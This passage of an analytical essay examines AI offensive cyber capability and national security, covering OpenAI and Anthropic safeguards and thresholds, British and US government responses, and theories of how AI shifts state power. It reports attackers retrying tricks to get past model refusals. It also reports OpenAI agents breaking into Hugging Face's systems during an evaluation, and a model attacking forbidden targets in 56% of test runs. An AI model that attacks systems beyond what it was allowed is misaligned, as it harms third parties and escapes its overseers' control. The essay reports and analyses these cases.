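Everyone else gets a model that refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten requests would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI relies on further layers to catch these attackers, including filters outside the model and stricter rules for accounts it considers risky. When it tested GPT-6.2, it found that resistance to such tricks had weakened in places and adjusted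 what the models refuse.

The limits also hinder defenders. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI wants its safeguards to cover both the danger from outside users and the danger of a model attacking something on its own initiative. During an earlier cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It later built a test that gave models a similar opportunity. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

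OpenAI decided both that the models were dangerous and that its safeguards were good enough for it to release them. AISI's results help outsiders check whether the models were dangerous but not whether the safeguards were good enough, because AISI switched the cyber safeguards off.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic started from a different list of dangers. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, set formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It listed cyber operations only as an area that needed more investigation. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so cyber operations may now have a formal threshold. In practice, the company restricts its Mythos models, much as OpenAI restricts the permissive version of GPT-6.2.

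Anthropic and OpenAI assess automated research differently. In its August risk report, Anthropic considered whether AI had doubled the speed of its research, while OpenAI asks whether a model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable assistant engineer. A model could pass either test and fail the other, so if only one company announces that it has crossed its threshold, we can't tell which has the more capable model.

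### A warning in Britain

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the results. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

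This warning rests on different evidence from the agency's November warnings. Early that month its head, Richard Horne, said an unprecedented rise in incidents was a real prospect, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could exploit old flaws on a much larger scale. Martin reported that three weeks later the agency attributed the rise in AI-assisted attacks largely to existing hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The December warning concerns what a leading model could do without its safeguards, and there was no public sign that criminals had such a model.

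The NCSC could reasonably issue such a warning on incomplete evidence, because a company loses almost nothing by disconnecting an old server from the internet, even if the danger turns out to be smaller than the agency feared. A company wrongly forced to withdraw a model would lose much more, so that decision ought to require stronger evidence.

### A withdrawal in the United States

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

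On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article argues that this is a licensing system in practice. Companies have a strong reason to cooperate with an officially voluntary scheme if officials can remove their models from sale.

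The 30-day limit also means that officials can find out what a model does alone, but will seldom have time to run a large trial of how much it helps people. A typical successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6 Astra less than two days, and testers can run several copies at once. Active Site's laboratory trial, however, lasted eight weeks, and RAND's hacking trial ran from September to January.

Outsiders know much less about the American tests than about the British ones. AISI published the number of runs, their cost, the protections on the network and its own configuration error. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information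 on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Without the criteria or results, the withdrawal is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic's models were. Their return is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic might have strengthened its safeguards in those 19 days, or officials might have finished their tests and found less danger than they feared.

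Some secrecy is justified because a published test can end up in training data, as OpenAI suspected had happened with ExploitBench, and detailed results could help attackers. But a government could keep the tasks secret and still publish what kinds of ability it tests, how many attempts it makes and what result would lead it to restrict a model.

### Dangerous abilities in a model

OpenAI, in its thresholds, and the NCSC, in its December warning, treat strategic significance as a property of the model. On this view, a capability matters to national security when a model can do something dangerous that few people or organisations could do before.

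Zero Energy, the attacks on a hardened browser, and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found with unreleased models all support this account. The evidence would be stronger if a model that passed such a test also succeeded against a network with active defenders, or if a company's records showed attackers reaching targets they had previously failed to reach.

A capability changes the balance between states only if one side gains more from it than the other. Suppose a country's computers contain 100 serious flaws and a new model can find 50 of them. If the country's own engineers use the model first and fix all 50, its rivals gain nothing from the model. If they fix only 20 in time, rivals can exploit the remaining 30, even though the model's test score is the same in both cases.

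A threshold for advanced abilities can also miss harm that requires only ordinary ones. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These methods would not count towards a Critical rating.

A company can argue that it has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows who will use it or how well others will defend themselves, so the model's ability is the only thing it can measure in time. This is a good argument for basing release decisions on capability thresholds, but a defence ministry that wants to know whether a rival has gained an advantage needs to look beyond the model.

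### The foundations of national power

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper OpenAI published in February, focuses on slower and broader changes. It argues that general advances in technology and economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Inventors developed it for commercial navigation, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

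The paper, which draws on interviews with senior security officials and experts, describes three ways AI could change relations between states. AI could alter their ability to deter or use force, the resources their power depends on, and their ability to understand their rivals.

Several countries rely on nuclear-armed submarines because an enemy can't easily find and destroy them. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might become detectable before the last of them had entered service.

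A tenfold gain is a demanding assumption. By the formula given earlier for partial speed-ups, AI could make a whole field ten times as fast only if no more than a tenth of the work stayed at its old pace, even if AI did the rest instantly. Building sensors and testing them at sea probably takes more than a tenth of the time. If it took 30% and AI didn't speed it up, the field could move at most about 3.3 times as fast. That would still mean 33 years of progress in a decade, enough to upset plans for a submarine that navies expect to use for about 40 years.

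On resources, the authors ask whether a country with ten times as much computing power as its rival would make discoveries decisively faster. They propose two new statistics. "National Inference Compute" would measure how fast a country can produce AI output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would measure how long it would take to redirect that capacity to a national purpose in an emergency. Both would be useful, but they measure inputs. A government that used its computers on the wrong problems could score well on both and gain little power.

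Judgments about how much an AI capability matters could affect the risk of war. If AI improves gradually with more computing power, a state that is behind has little reason to attack the leader. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, the weaker state might prefer to strike first. Suppose an attack on the leader's data centres would certainly stop its progress and would cause the weaker state 30 units of harm, while a decisive advantage for the leader would cause it 100. The attack would seem worthwhile once the weaker state put the chance of such an advantage above 30%. Because that estimate depends on what the weaker state believes, an exaggerated claim about a harmless model could still lead to an attack.

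Pruet and colleagues also describe a case between these two, "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. Results since then fit that description fairly well. One OpenAI model failed Zero Energy on every attempt and its successor succeeded on every attempt, while METR found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation.

AI could also shorten the time that states can keep some secrets. The paper separates facts about people, such as what ministers decided in private, from facts about the physical world, which a capable enough scientist or AI system could work out without spying. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but outside researchers later discovered it independently. A data centre where AI was making such discoveries might look like any other from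 outside, so rivals would get little warning.

Published evidence for this account would include a lasting acceleration in militarily useful research, or proof that countries with more computing power make more important discoveries. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is some evidence, but it concerns only AI research. The cryptographic weaknesses are more direct evidence because, ten months earlier, the paper had listed advances in codebreaking among its examples of disruptive science. They show that AI can contribute to one such advance, but evidence from a single field does not show a general acceleration.

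The account's main weakness is that very few developments could prove it wrong. National power changes over decades and for many reasons, so no one could say within a year or two whether AI had shifted it. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's impact on science and no sound way to project that impact forward. They wrote in February that AI output had not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in governments treating computing power as a vital resource, although the paper warns that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI.

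### Whether institutions can use it

Two political scientists, whose work Steckler summarises, put more weight on what happens after an invention. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in his "adoption-capacity theory" that how quickly a military adopts a technology depends on money and on how much the military must reorganise itself. Jeffrey Ding criticises the "innovation fallacy", his term for the belief that inventing a technology is enough to gain an advantage from it. He argues that military advantage depends on a state's capacity to spread the technology through its institutions.

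Many of the officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed agreed. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

Steckler, a former army aviation officer, uses the US Army's fitness test to show how slowly the American military changes. The Army began developing a replacement for its test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run in 2013, and settled on one in 2025. He identifies eight kinds of barrier to military AI, including technical problems, culture, procurement and oversight. Data is one of the more basic barriers. A navy official said the service captures only "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce.

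Ukraine's drones are some of the best evidence for this account. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. The technology is not especially advanced, since it builds on ideas used in American weapons for decades. Ukraine has benefited because it could fit cheap modules to large numbers of drones and change its methods during combat. The drones still need human pilots, and their strikes remain imprecise.

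The Iran war is another example, because Maven greatly increased the number of targets the United States could process but did not bring the country strategic success. The same pattern appears in open-source software, where AI has found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them.

How a country adopts AI in peacetime may not predict what it would do in a crisis, however. Steckler expects a total war against a rival such as China to lower most of the barriers, because leaders would spend more, shorten reviews and accept more risk. But building factories and training operators takes time, and he warns that by then it might be too late. An assessment based only on how slowly a military adopts AI today could therefore underestimate what it would achieve after a year of fighting.

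A more serious objection is that some uses of AI require little institutional change. A few people at an intelligence agency could give an unrestricted model an objective and let it attack a network, without new doctrine, training or equipment for anyone else. Steckler accepts that software is easier to build and spread than autonomous drones, though he expects it to face some of the same obstacles. Adoption therefore seems to matter most for conventional forces and for defence, where thousands of organisations have to update their systems, and least for secret attacks that a small team can carry out.

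Cryptography shows the difference. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that a future quantum computer could use to break widely used encryption. The US standards agency NIST announced a competition for replacements in 2016, and Pruet and colleagues point out that even a quick solution would have taken organisations many years to adopt. The weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 do not affect the new standards, so they would pose little threat to a country whose banks and ministries had already switched. A country that still relied on the affected methods could lose important secrets to a rival with a small team of mathematicians and a good model.
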